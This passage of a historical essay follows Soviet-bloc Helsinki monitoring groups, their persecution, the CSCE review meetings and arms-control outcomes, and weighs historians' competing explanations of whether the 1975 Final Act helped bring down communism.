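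The boys gave a clearer account. A police captain and an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had questioned them about church, Vatican Radio and their visits to Petkus. The two men threatened to keep them out of higher education unless they gave incriminating evidence against Petkus. The boys refused, and after the summer holidays they learned that the school had expelled them. The group's Document 15 set out these findings and concluded that there was reason to think the KGB had ordered the expulsions. *Moscow Helsinki Group 1976-1982* (2021), published by A Chronicle of Current Events, an online edition of the dissidents' underground journal, dates the document to between October and December 1976.

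The group then had to get its documents out of the country. For the first six, it typed 35 copies of each and sent them by registered post, one to Brezhnev's office and the rest to embassies in Moscow. Brezhnev's office returned receipts for all six, but none of the embassy copies arrived. After that, the group relied on Western correspondents and on people who could reach ambassadors. The American commission's staff translated the documents and sent them to the other CSCE governments.

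Alekseeva emigrated in early 1977 and represented the group abroad. On 3 June she testified in Washington at a hearing published in the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1977). Lidia Voronina, who had investigated on the group's behalf the persecution of Pentecostals, also testified. Members of the commission then joined the American delegation to Belgrade. On 6 October the delegation's head, Arthur Goldberg, told the other 34 governments that people must not lose educational opportunities for expressing their faith.

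Goldberg's speech did not name the seven boys, and he may have had other cases in mind. A detailed account of one school, which named the officers, had become a general principle by the time he spoke in Belgrade. Petkus, whom the boys had refused to incriminate, joined the new Lithuanian Helsinki group. In July 1978 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, seven in a labour camp and five in internal exile.

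### Groups in other countries

Monitors in Ukraine and Lithuania founded groups in November 1976. Others followed in Georgia in January 1977 and in Armenia that April. All four groups were worse placed than the Moscow group. Kyiv had almost no Western reporters and no diplomats who could accept documents, so the Ukrainians depended on the Moscow group to pass their reports on. More than 30 of the Moscow group's documents covered repression in Ukraine. On the Ukrainian group's first day, attackers struck the apartment of its leader, Mykola Rudenko, and wounded another member, Oksana Meshko.

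In Czechoslovakia, about 240 people signed a declaration called Charter 77, which became public in January 1977. It compared life in the country with the Final Act and with the two UN human rights covenants, which Czechoslovakia had ratified and published among its laws in 1976. The signatories thus relied on hard law as well as soft law. So did the Moscow group, which cited the covenant on civil and political rights when it complained that the Soviet Union had no published law on emigration. Nobody could enforce the covenants inside the Soviet bloc, but critics could base legal arguments on them, and foreign governments might repeat those arguments at the meeting that the Final Act provided for.

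The Polish opposition had different origins. Intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee in September 1976 to help workers punished for striking that summer. It broadened its work in 1977 and renamed itself the Committee for Social Self-Defence. A separate Polish Helsinki Committee grew out of it only after a visit from an American campaigner in September 1979. The Helsinki Committee later reported on the repression of Solidarity, the independent trade union.

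That campaigner was Jeri Laber of Helsinki Watch, an American group that later grew into Human Rights Watch. Snyder (2009), in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War*, traces the group's origins to Goldberg, who thought after Belgrade that the United States needed a private monitoring group like the one in Moscow. The Ford Foundation gave Helsinki Watch $400,000 for two years. Columbia University Library's *Human Rights Watch records* date its founding to 1978, while an early report by the group gives February 1979.

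Helsinki Watch put much of its effort into making individual prisoners familiar to the American public. Laber photographed dissidents in Moscow, and *Life* magazine published the pictures. One report paired a photograph of Orlov smiling before the arrest with one of Orlov looking weary in exile seven years later. The group also lobbied diplomats. In 1981, after 25 days in Eastern Europe, Laber went to the second review meeting, in Madrid, and briefed 14 ambassadors from NATO and neutral countries. Many of them seemed to Laber to be thinking for the first time about what the violations did to particular people.

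In November 1982, Helsinki committees from eight Western countries formed an international federation. One reason was that Soviet officials could easily dismiss American criticism as part of Ronald Reagan's foreign policy, and the founders hoped European criticism would be harder to ignore. But several of the national committees had only one member at first, and groups in Eastern Europe could not safely join.

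Contact across the border was often poor. Only some of Helsinki Watch's letters reached dissidents in Czechoslovakia, and news of its founding reached them more reliably through Voice of America radio. In late 1981 one Czech dissident told Laber that he had assumed the group was dormant. Ivan Havel, whose brother Václav was in prison for his work with the Charter movement, told Laber that economic pressure might now achieve more than public statements. In Hungary, Laber advised people against forming a Helsinki group because it might endanger them.

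Snyder thinks this network was a fundamental reason human rights stayed prominent in East-West relations. The evidence comes largely from Helsinki Watch's files and from interviews with its leaders, who had strong reasons to judge their own work favorably. Some of the people they helped also judged it favorably. In 1985 a Yugoslav dissident wrote that the group had "literally saved" others from very long prison sentences.

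### Arrests and sentences

The Soviet leadership hesitated before attacking the monitors. The National Security Archive finds unusually few arrests of human rights activists in 1975 and 1976, and attributes this to concern for détente (the easing of tension with the West) and for the standing of Western European communist parties. The KGB was still watching closely. In December 1975 its chief, Yuri Andropov, gave Soviet leaders precise numbers of political prisoners in a briefing that appears in the Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016).

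The hesitation ended in January 1977. In a memorandum of 5 January, listed in the Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* (1977), the KGB proposed measures to the party leadership to end the groups' "hostile activity". On 20 January the Central Committee's secretariat passed a resolution against Orlov, Aleksandr Ginzburg, Rudenko and Venclova, the poet who had gone to the school in Vilnius. Venclova had left the country, but the police arrested Orlov, Ginzburg and Rudenko in February, and Anatoly Shcharansky, another founder of the Moscow group, in March.

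By May 1981 the U.S. Helsinki Commission could list 45 members of the five Soviet groups who were in prison, camp, exile, forced psychiatric treatment or custody awaiting trial. Nine had been sentenced before they joined.

| Group | Founded | Members on the list, May 1981 | One of the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | May 1976 | 8 | Yuri Orlov: 7 years in camp, 5 in exile |
| Ukrainian | November 1976 | 28 | Levko Lukyanenko: 10 years in camp, 5 in exile |
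| Lithuanian | November 1976 | 5 | Viktoras Petkus: 3 years in prison, 7 in camp, 5 in exile |
| Georgian | January 1977 | 1 | Merab Kostava: 3 years in camp, 2 in exile |
| Armenian | April 1977 | 3 | Robert Nazaryan: 5 years in camp, 2 in exile |

The usual charge was "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" or "anti-Soviet slander". Prosecutors also brought ordinary criminal charges against members of the Ukrainian group. Courts convicted one of possessing narcotics, another of owning an illegal weapon (a hunting knife), and two of attempted rape. The Moscow group believed the authorities were fabricating such cases. In its documents, it also described beatings by "unknown" assailants and accused the Kyiv KGB of driving Pyotr Vins, a member of the Ukrainian group, to a forest and beating him there. Some prisoners received a second sentence just before the first ended.

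Three members of the Ukrainian group, Oleksa Tykhy, Yuri Lytvyn and the poet Vasyl Stus, died as prisoners in 1984 and 1985. Anatoly Marchenko, a founder of the Moscow group, died in prison in December 1986 after a long hunger strike.

The persecution reached far beyond the Helsinki groups. In 1979 and 1980 the West learned of 147 arrests for religious activity in the Soviet Union, including 84 arrests of Baptists. Arrests of dissidents rose sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983, eight years after the Soviet Union signed the Final Act.

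The police arrested monitors shortly before the review meetings in Belgrade and Madrid, so the prospect of a meeting did not protect them. It may have affected the timing of some trials. Orlov and Shcharansky waited more than a year in custody, and their trials began only after the Belgrade meeting closed. But a court sentenced Rudenko and Tykhy on 1 July 1977, while diplomats were in Belgrade preparing for the meeting.

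The numbering of the Moscow group's documents roughly shows how much the arrests hurt it. The group issued 19 documents from May 1976 to January 1977, only six from April to November, and more than 40 in the following year. Despite this recovery, it kept losing members. The Soviet Union stripped Petro Grigorenko of citizenship while he was abroad for medical treatment, and other members emigrated, some by force. In May 1980 the KGB told one member that it considered the group a "hostile association".

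On 6 September 1982 the last three members of the Moscow Helsinki Group who were still free, Elena Bonner, Sofia Kalistratova and Naum Meiman, announced that the group was ending its work. The authorities had opened a criminal case against Kalistratova, a lawyer in her seventies. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, the group produced 195 reports in its six years.

### Three review meetings

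About 400 delegates met in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978. Apart from two weeks of formal speeches, they met in private and kept no transcript. The American delegates named six prisoners: Orlov, Ginzburg, Shcharansky, Rudenko, Tykhy and Iosif Begun. Goldberg explained that the United States had already raised such cases privately at the highest level, "without substantial success". Soviet delegates replied that even mentioning the prisoners violated Principle VI.

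Goldberg answered this objection on 17 November with two arguments. First, intervention in international law means coercion, such as the use or threat of force. If criticism counted, almost all diplomacy would be unlawful. Second, Principle VI covers only matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and human rights obligations under the UN Charter and other treaties are not purely domestic. Goldberg also rejected the defence that the prisoners had just broken Soviet law. He said a government may limit rights by law, but other governments may judge whether the limits meet international standards and whether a charge of theft or espionage is a pretext.

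Goldberg's second argument relied heavily on binding law. A day earlier, Buchanan had agreed that the Final Act was not legally binding. The delegates were meeting because of the Act, but part of the case against the Soviet Union there rested on treaties.

Soviet and Eastern European delegates soon began to criticise racism and economic injustice in the West. The U.S. Helsinki Commission saw this as a tacit admission that human rights were a proper subject for the meeting. Finnemore and Sikkink propose that a government has recognised a norm if it feels it must justify a breach. The Soviet reply only partly meets that test. Criticising the West was an easy way to change the subject, and the Soviet delegates did not explain or defend the arrests of the people Goldberg had named.

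The concluding document was short. Sixteen delegations had proposed a general reaffirmation of human rights, which an American delegate called a minimal and necessary part of any result. Hungary, Bulgaria and East Germany made proposals on the right to work, women's rights and the UN covenants. None of these proposals won the consensus needed for inclusion. The delegates recorded that they had exchanged views and disagreed, and they set the next meeting for Madrid in 1980. A questioner in the British parliament pointed out that the final text did not mention human rights, although Shcharansky had by then spent 400 days in prison without outside contact (Hansard, 1978).

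The American commission nevertheless judged the meeting a success because it had made human rights a regular part of East-West diplomacy. The commission submitted its report on 17 May 1978, the day before a Moscow court sentenced Orlov.

NATO governments had been tracking compliance too. According to NATO (1978), they had agreed in October 1975 to prepare a report before each of their ministerial meetings. An earlier report in that series, from the spring of 1978, found that Warsaw Pact countries had taken a few more steps to carry out the Final Act during the last weeks of the Belgrade meeting. NATO also saw signs that these countries were retreating on humanitarian cases and returning to repression.

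The Final Act may have had a quicker effect on American law. In 1977 Congress relaxed the rules that kept out foreign visitors because of their political affiliations, and Goldberg presented this as a response to the Final Act. The change is a small example of a soft-law text leading to a domestic statute, although Goldberg had an interest in showing that the United States was keeping its promises.

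The Madrid meeting opened in November 1980 and lasted until September 1983. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and in December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law and suspended Solidarity. The delegates broke off for most of 1982. The text they eventually agreed on included commitments on religious freedom and on the right of workers to form and join trade unions. It also scheduled meetings of experts on human rights, held in Ottawa in 1985, and on contacts between people, held in Bern in 1986. Both ended without an agreed document. The most consequential decision at Madrid was to open a conference on military confidence-building in Stockholm in January 1984.

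The third meeting, in Vienna, ran from November 1986 to January 1989. Under its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union had begun to free its political prisoners. Shcharansky had left in an exchange in February 1986 and Orlov in October. Soviet diplomats surprised the Vienna meeting by offering to hold a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments made their consent conditional on further releases and freer emigration, a method known as linkage, and agreed only in January 1989.

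The Vienna text recognised the right of citizens to promote human rights, alone or with others, which is what the Moscow group had claimed to be doing in 1976. It also created a complaints procedure with four steps:

- A government can ask another for information about a case, and the other must reply.
- It can request a meeting between the two governments.
- It can inform all the other CSCE states.
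- It can raise the case at a CSCE conference.

The procedure had no judge and no penalty, but a government could no longer answer a complaint by saying that foreigners had no right to raise the subject. Governments with complaints also no longer had to wait years for the next review meeting. The Czechoslovak police arrested Václav Havel at a demonstration in Prague the same week that ministers gathered to close the Vienna meeting.

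The rules on family reunification show how the commitments became more precise. In 1975 governments promised to decide on requests "as expeditiously as possible". At Madrid they set a normal limit of six months, and at Vienna they cut it to three. Actual emigration was less steady. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, fewer than 1,000 in 1984, the year after governments agreed to the six-month limit, and about 71,000 in 1989. The Moscow group had warned in 1979 that the authorities opened and closed the "spigot" for tactical reasons.

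In June 1990 a conference in Copenhagen added detailed commitments on free elections and the rule of law, and set a four-week deadline for answers under the Vienna procedure. That November, in the Charter of Paris, the leaders of the CSCE states declared democracy to be the only system of government for their nations. Over fifteen years the human rights commitments became more precise and their procedures tighter, but they remained soft law because none of these texts was a treaty. Whether the commitments helped to end communist rule is disputed.

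### From notices of manoeuvres to a treaty on weapons

The military promises of 1975 were modest. Each state would give the others 21 days' notice of any exercise with more than 25,000 troops. For the Soviet Union, this applied only within 250 kilometres of its European borders. States could invite foreign observers, and the text described the whole arrangement as voluntary.

The Stockholm conference replaced these promises with much stronger ones in September 1986.

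| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of exercise that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Area covered in the Soviet Union | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | Invitation optional | Invitation compulsory from 17,000 troops |
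| Inspection on the ground | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right to refuse |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Non-binding |

Under the Stockholm Document, a state that suspected an unannounced military exercise could demand an inspection, and the host state had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. After resisting foreign inspectors on its soil for decades, the Soviet Union first accepted them for military exercises under a document that was not legally binding.

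Binding limits came four years later. The Vienna meeting allowed for new talks on conventional forces, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members opened in March 1989. On 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and gave inspectors the right to check compliance. The parties later destroyed more than 50,000 weapons.

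This is the closest the Helsinki process came to turning soft law into hard law, but the treaty did not simply make the Final Act's commitments binding. It limited the number of weapons, a subject on which the Final Act had expressed only general hopes. It also grew partly out of the talks on force reductions in Central Europe that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had held without result since 1973. The notices of manoeuvres never became a treaty obligation, and the text that took them over, the Vienna Document of November 1990, was also non-binding. The Helsinki process contributed years of practice with notices, observers and inspections, and the framework in which the two alliances agreed to negotiate.

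Under the deal, a government that announced its military exercises received the same information from its rivals and could check much of it. On human rights, the Soviet government received nothing comparable for letting Orlov publish reports, and could hope at most for better relations with the West.

The weapons treaty was legally binding, but Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended theirs.

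## What historians say the Final Act caused

Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed fourteen years after the Helsinki summit, and some of the people who took over had spent years quoting the Final Act. Historians disagree about how closely the two are connected. Kramer points out in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that the division of Europe seemed as stark as ever in the mid-1980s, and no one expected the communist governments to fall peacefully by the end of the decade. Anyone judging the Final Act in 1985 would probably have called it a failure.

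The British historian Timothy Garton Ash dismissed the claim that the conference transformed Eastern Europe as a "Helsinki myth" constructed afterwards. Daniel Thomas's phrase "Helsinki effect" became the label for the opposite view. *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt* (Peter and Wentker 2012), a German collection of archival studies, set out to find where the truth lies between the two.

Which effect a historian has in mind matters a lot. The Final Act could have weakened the governments that fell, made their fall more peaceful, or only changed particular decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner. Evidence about single decisions is much easier to find than evidence about the fall of a political system.

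### The case for a Helsinki effect

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the Final Act gave opposition groups a common platform and changed the East-West agenda. Baptists, Ukrainian nationalists, would-be emigrants and Czech playwrights had little in common, but after 1975 they could all appeal to the same text, and foreign governments had a continuing reason to ask about them. One-party rule depends on keeping people from organising outside the party, and Thomas argues that these changes undermined it and contributed significantly to its largely peaceful end.

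Thomas argues against realists, who explain what states do by power and material interests and expect norms to matter very little. In *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe*, a chapter in the 1999 book that introduced the spiral model, Thomas disclaims any attempt to reduce 1989 to one cause and accepts that Helsinki's effect varied between countries. The chapter also calls human rights a norm "binding on all the states of Europe". The Final Act wasn't legally binding, so the argument requires that governments felt bound, or at least found it damaging to admit that they didn't.

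By the early 1980s many of the monitors were in labour camps, where a common platform was of little use to them. Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) helps address this difficulty by describing how the network abroad expanded in response to the arrests. In *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* (2019), Badalassi and Snyder add that the commitment to further meetings was essential because it let pressure build over many years.

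This network still needed governments. Pap (2025), in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, reports Andrei Zagorski's finding that private groups never gained direct access to the CSCE and had to work through Western delegations. Kalinovsky (2017), in *New Histories of the End of the Cold War*, discusses Gregory Domber's research on Poland, where the American government provided a significant part of these private organisations' funding. Domber still credits the Poles themselves with the crucial role in keeping the resistance alive.

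Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018), a diplomatic history drawing on archives in eight countries, focuses more on how the Cold War was settled. When it ended, governments had to agree on whether Germany could unite and which alliance it could join. The Final Act already contained principles for both questions: frontiers can change peacefully and by agreement, and every state may belong to an alliance or stay out of one.

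Diplomats fought over the clause on frontiers from April 1974 to March 1975, and West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, refused to sign without it, according to Bencsik's *Immutability, Inviolability, Permeability* (2025). The clause on alliances came up at the White House on 31 May 1990, when President George Bush asked Gorbachev whether the Helsinki principle that states may choose their alliances applied to Germany. Gorbachev agreed that it did. He had few good alternatives by then, and the principle probably did more to make the concession easier to accept than to force it.

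In a hostile review, Sempa accuses Morgan of believing that ideas matter more than geopolitics, and of leaving out Ronald Reagan's arms build-up and American support for anti-communist rebels. But Sempa concedes that Western leaders invoked the Helsinki principles while managing the end of the Cold War. The claim about the settlement therefore mostly stands, since principles can shape a settlement without causing the collapse that made it necessary.

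### Explanations that give Helsinki little part

By the early 1980s the communist governments seemed to have beaten their critics. Edward Lucas, writing for the think tank CEPA on the Final Act's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, notes that dissidents seriously challenged communist rule only in Poland, where martial law ended the challenge. He thinks economic, political and moral decay destroyed the system. People queued for food, put up with petty officials and resented Russian rule, while Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher increased the pressure from outside.

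Lucas grants that Helsinki probably contributed something, and gives Poland as an example. Poland's communists had long told Poles that only Soviet protection kept the Germans from taking back the territories they had lost. Western acceptance of Poland's border weakened this argument, so the part of the bargain that Western critics hated most may have hurt the Polish government. But West Germany had accepted that border in a 1970 treaty with Poland, and Bencsik thinks the conference gave Poland and East Germany no more on borders than West Germany had already promised.

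Robert Brier, whose work Bencsik summarises, goes further than Lucas and denies that the Helsinki process created the dissident movements. He is clearly right about some of them, because Soviet dissidents had been circulating their underground journal since 1968. Brier also considers the movements' part in the fall of communism almost negligible. Garton Ash also rejects the Helsinki effect, but he gives much of the credit for the fall to brave opposition figures inside the communist countries. He ranks Western policy second or third, behind them and domestic economic and social causes.

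Kotkin and Gross's *Uncivil Society* (2009) focuses on the rulers rather than the opposition. It explains 1989 as the bankruptcy of the communist establishment, the "uncivil society" of the title. Communist governments borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods, could not repay the loans in hard currency, and borrowed more to cover the old debts, much as in a Ponzi scheme. Some establishments then gave up power, while "political bank runs" brought down others. In an ordinary bank run, people withdraw their savings because they expect everyone else to. Similarly, people can stop obeying a government once they see others in the streets and the police standing by. This can happen without a strong existing opposition or a declaration on human rights.

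The debt was real, but it doesn't explain every government's fall. Romania, one of the three countries Kotkin and Gross examine, had repaid its foreign debt by the time its government fell. A review in The New York Review of Books found much of value in their book but objected to their singling out one element as the key to 1989.

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union stopped competing with the West because global production was changing. Western companies were spreading research and manufacturing across borders, and Soviet industry, largely shut out of this, fell further behind. They conclude that such material pressures influenced Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s far more than earlier scholars had thought.

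The timing needs explaining, because Soviet growth had been slowing for years. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg sets out their explanation that the top leaders began to agonise over the decline only in the early 1980s, when it had become undeniable. According to Wohlforth, new policy ideas reached the top in 1982 and 1983, shortly before Gorbachev took power.

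English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence*, objects that this account leaves out the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Economic decline can give leaders a strong reason to change course without determining which course they choose. The Soviet leadership could have cut its spending abroad and kept its political prisoners in jail. Economic decline therefore explains Moscow's retreat abroad more convincingly than its relaxation of rule at home.

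### Pressure that the police could not stop

Douglas Selvage, a historian of the communist security services, accepts most of what the sceptics say about the dissidents but still finds a Helsinki effect. His chapter in Badalassi and Snyder's volume, which Pap summarises, uses the services' own documents, which show that the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, were effective. Between 1980 and 1982, the authorities crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc.

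But their reach ended at the border. The Stasi could not arrest Helsinki Watch, the American commission or sympathetic diplomats, who went on lobbying. The communist governments needed Western credit, trade and arms control agreements, so Western negotiators could ask for something in return. A government that wanted a loan had to consider how its treatment of prisoners or would-be emigrants looked to the lender. Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage". Bencsik, summarising the same research, dates the effect from 1982, when economic weakness had left several governments facing bankruptcy without Western loans and trade. This is close to the date Brooks and Wohlforth give for when decline began to worry the Soviet leadership, although the two accounts rest on different evidence.

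East Germany shows how linkage could work without a written condition. In 1983 West Germany agreed in confidence to a loan of a billion marks. The contract did not mention the border or restrict how East Germany could spend the money. East Germany nevertheless removed the automatic shooting devices along the border by November 1984, and its guards harassed Western visitors less. In 1984, after people began seeking asylum in Western embassies, it also let about 40,000 people leave. But it refused to lower the age at which its citizens could travel to the West. Stephan Kieninger, the historian who reconstructed the deal, thinks the loan at first saved East Germany from insolvency but later contributed to its collapse.

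Wilfried Loth, in the closing chapter of Peter and Wentker's volume, argues that Poland granted a general amnesty to political prisoners in July 1986 because it urgently needed new Western credit. He says East Germany allowed more travel in 1987 for the same reason. Arms control was also an incentive. In the summer of 1980, Moscow became more flexible on family reunification, visas and foreign journalists, partly to win Western consent to a disarmament conference. East Germany protested because it expected the concessions to encourage its own citizens to leave.

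Western governments disagreed about how to apply the pressure. President Jimmy Carter supported Soviet dissidents in public. French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing criticised this as unhelpful in a 1977 interview, and West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately thought it did harm. Both men preferred to raise individual cases in confidence while expanding trade. Loth sides with them and notes that Reagan later adopted the same method, because he cared more about getting exit permits for Soviet Pentecostals than about condemning Moscow again. It is hard to know how much the quiet requests would have achieved if nobody had been publicising the cases.

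Concessions did not always weaken the government that made them. According to research that Bencsik cites, East German officials used emigration as a safety valve. They usually refused first applications, but were more likely to let people leave who had applied repeatedly and taken some part in opposition. They refused to let skilled workers leave if the economy needed them. Each departure satisfied a Western demand, and many also removed an opponent of the government.

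Linkage also did not depend on the Final Act. The American Jackson-Vanik amendment tied trade privileges to freedom of emigration before the Helsinki summit. West German trade with the Soviet Union grew sixfold between 1969 and 1979, starting with Bonn's own policy towards the East. Credit gave the West leverage, and the Final Act added a list of commitments that the Soviet bloc had already signed and regular occasions to demand that it keep them.

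Csaba Békés, a Hungarian historian, thinks scholars overrate Basket III, on human contacts, and that Basket II, on trade and industry, mattered much more because it helped make the East dependent and indebted. Bencsik argues that neither promises of freer travel nor debt had much force alone, but that an indebted government could no longer easily ignore the promises. This seems the most plausible account of the particular concessions. It also explains why, in Bencsik's article, the concessions that Western money bought were almost all about travel and emigration, although dissidents mostly campaigned on Principle VII, on human rights in general.

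### Six countries compared

If the Final Act or the debt brought down communism, its fall should have varied from country to country according to how strongly each factor applied there. It did vary across the region, but mostly in when and how communist rule ended.

| Country | Debt to the West in the 1980s | Opposition before 1988 | Notable concessions | End of communist rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
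| Poland | Heavy | Solidarity, underground after 1981 | Amnesty for political prisoners, 1986 | Talks and a partly free election, 1989 |
| Hungary | Heavy | Small circles | Passports for travel to the West without an exit visa | Talks in 1989, free elections in 1990 |
| East Germany | Heavy | Few monitors, many applicants to emigrate | Shooting devices removed, more travel and emigration | Mass protests, autumn 1989 |
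| Czechoslovakia | Light | Charter 77 | Few | Mass protests, November 1989 |
| Romania | Heavy at first, repaid by 1989 | Very little | Few | Violent uprising, December 1989 |
| Albania (did not sign until September 1991) | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Protests and elections, 1990 to 1992 |

Poland and Hungary fit Selvage's argument best. Both needed Western lenders, made concessions and ended communist rule through negotiation. But Hungary had begun to open its border with Austria before 1975. In 1968 it made visas easier for Austrians to get, and by 1971 it had finished clearing the mines from the border. In 1987 it decided to let citizens travel to the West without an exit visa. It received a West German loan of a billion marks the same year, though Bencsik finds no evidence that Hungary made the decision in exchange for the loan.

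Czechoslovakia fits Thomas's argument less well. Charter 77 was the best-known group in Eastern Europe to base its case on the Final Act, yet the government conceded very little, and its border regime was nearly as harsh as Romania's. It owed the West much less money than Poland did and had less reason to listen. Without financial leverage, a strong appeal to Helsinki seems to have achieved little for more than a decade. But when the government fell in 1989, Charter 77's leaders were already known at home and abroad, and one of them, Václav Havel, became president within weeks. The Final Act may have done more to prepare the country's next leaders than to weaken the government they replaced.

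East Germany produced almost no Helsinki groups until 1985, because its police stopped them early. Instead, the number of people applying to leave jumped after the Final Act became known. Debt did little to change what the East German government believed. At the Vienna meeting it joined Romania in resisting Western ideas of human rights, which the rest of the bloc had begun to accept. Western money could apparently buy particular favours from the leadership without making it accept the principle behind them.

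Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, tried to escape the pressure by paying off the debt and tightening control. Selvage considers such self-sufficiency the only way a bloc government could have prevented a Helsinki effect in the 1980s, and only Romania attempted it. Romania was also the only bloc country where communist rule ended in large-scale violence. Paying off the debt may have contributed, since a government that doesn't depend on lenders has fewer outside reasons to avoid violence. But this is one case, and Ceaușescu's personal rule may explain the violence just as well.

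Albania offers a comparison because it did not sign the Final Act until September 1991, after its communists had already allowed opposition parties. They lost power in 1992, about two years after most of Eastern Europe's other communist parties, so the Final Act was evidently not necessary for one-party rule to end. Hamit Kaba, whose chapter Pap reviews, found in newly opened Albanian archives that the country's leaders rejected the conference on ideological grounds and because they recognised that their stability at home required isolation. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the Final Act helped elsewhere, because a government that refuses to sign for fear of outside contact will be unusual in many other ways, and nobody can attribute the two-year delay to the missing signature.

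The six countries also influenced one another. Poland's election encouraged Hungarians, Hungary's open border let East Germans escape, and the fall of the Berlin Wall showed Czechs and Slovaks that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks. Each collapse lowered the risk of joining in the next one, much as in Granovetter's model of a crowd. The later collapses, such as those in Czechoslovakia and Romania, may therefore have resulted mainly from the earlier ones, regardless of those countries' debts or promises. The first collapses depended heavily on Moscow's change of policy, which affected the whole bloc at once.

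### What Gorbachev's circle took from Helsinki

Loth writes that the Helsinki process did not lead directly to the revolutions of 1989. For years the Final Act encouraged dissidents inside the bloc, but it also led governments to expand their security services. In Loth's view, it could break the system only after it had influenced some of the rulers, above all Gorbachev. These rulers began to realise that the human rights they had professed applied to them too, and they adopted reforms that ruled out further repression by force.

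The order of events supports part of this. Gorbachev spoke of "freedom of choice" for nations at a party conference in June 1988, and more clearly at the United Nations that December. In *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, von Saal (2014) uses Moscow archives and interviews to trace how the Final Act increased the pressure for democracy inside the Soviet Union. In earlier work that Loth cites, von Saal found that public debate there exploded in the second half of 1988 and in 1989. Large civic movements mostly formed after people had reason to believe that the government would not shoot. On this evidence, Moscow changed without the opposition forcing it to, and this change gave the opposition its opportunity.

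Gorbachev's reasons for changing policy are less clear. He may have come to believe in the Final Act's principles. Morgan writes that Gorbachev's core commitments reflected Western values and that he brought Soviet policy "into line with the Final Act". That may describe the outcome correctly without showing that the Final Act produced his beliefs.

The Final Act, which Brezhnev had signed, may also have helped Gorbachev argue for reform against the party's conservatives. Lucas quotes Ian Bond, an analyst at the Centre for European Reform, who notes that Gorbachev could present the reforms as merely carrying out what the Soviet Union had already signed. This resembles Schimmelfennig's rhetorical action, except that the government's own leader was the one using its past commitments.

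In a chapter in Badalassi and Snyder's volume, Oliver Bange argues that Soviet leaders under Gorbachev traded concessions on human rights for progress in the military talks. The Stasi saw this as a "sell-out" of security at home in exchange for military security. On this account, Gorbachev need not have believed in Principle VII, as long as Western governments cared enough about it to offer progress in the military talks in return.

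These motives can coexist, but the Final Act's influence depends on which one was at work. It mattered most if it changed Gorbachev's beliefs, and somewhat less if it made an existing reform easier to defend. If he was bargaining with the West, it mainly helped define which concessions the West wanted.

Reform and the Helsinki network both contributed to protest in Latvia. A group called Helsinki-86 planned a gathering in Riga on 14 June 1987 to remember the more than 15,000 people the Soviet authorities had deported in 1941. Silke Berndsen, writing in Peter and Wentker's volume, describes how Latvian émigrés publicised the plan, including at a press conference beside the CSCE meeting in Vienna. Seventeen American senators wrote to Gorbachev that they would treat the official response as a sign of how serious the new policy of openness was. About 1,000 people took part, some 3,000 more gathered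 in nearby parks, and the police largely left them alone. Estonians and Lithuanians who attended went home promising similar demonstrations.

Ten years earlier the organisers would probably have gone to a labour camp. Helsinki-86 benefited from the protection and publicity that the earlier monitors' allies had built up, but its aims were national, and the mass movements that followed soon became more important than the group. When an Estonian back from Riga proposed a Helsinki group, the dissident Lagle Parek answered that the time for such groups had passed. Viktoras Petkus revived the Lithuanian group in 1988, but it had little effect. The popular fronts that led the independence movements appealed first to the Soviet constitution and later to self-determination and the illegality of the Soviet annexation.

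For the rest of the bloc, the important change was that Gorbachev stopped guaranteeing its governments. According to Kalinovsky, by 1988 they could no longer count on Soviet troops or money, so they had to turn to Western creditors, and they could hope for leniency only if they took Western concerns about human rights into account. The debts, the new Soviet policy and the long campaign over rights had separate histories before then, but together they left the governments with very few choices.

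### What archives can settle about one case

Historians have used archives to correct some old assumptions. The security services' files confirm that the monitors worried them, but also that they could suppress most of the groups. Records from several capitals link particular concessions to credit or arms talks. These records also make it hard to argue that the Final Act had no effect.

However, the same document can support rival explanations. On 10 December 1981, the Soviet leadership decided to leave the suppression of Solidarity to the Polish army, even if it might fail. Andropov told colleagues they had to put their own country first. Loth reads this as evidence that Moscow had become too dependent on economic cooperation with the West to risk losing it, which is close to Selvage's argument. Wohlforth treats Soviet restraint during the Polish crisis as an early sign that a declining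 power found the burden of using force too great, and he finds Gorbachev's restraint in 1989 unsurprising for the same reason. If Wohlforth is right, Moscow would have held back even without the Helsinki conference.

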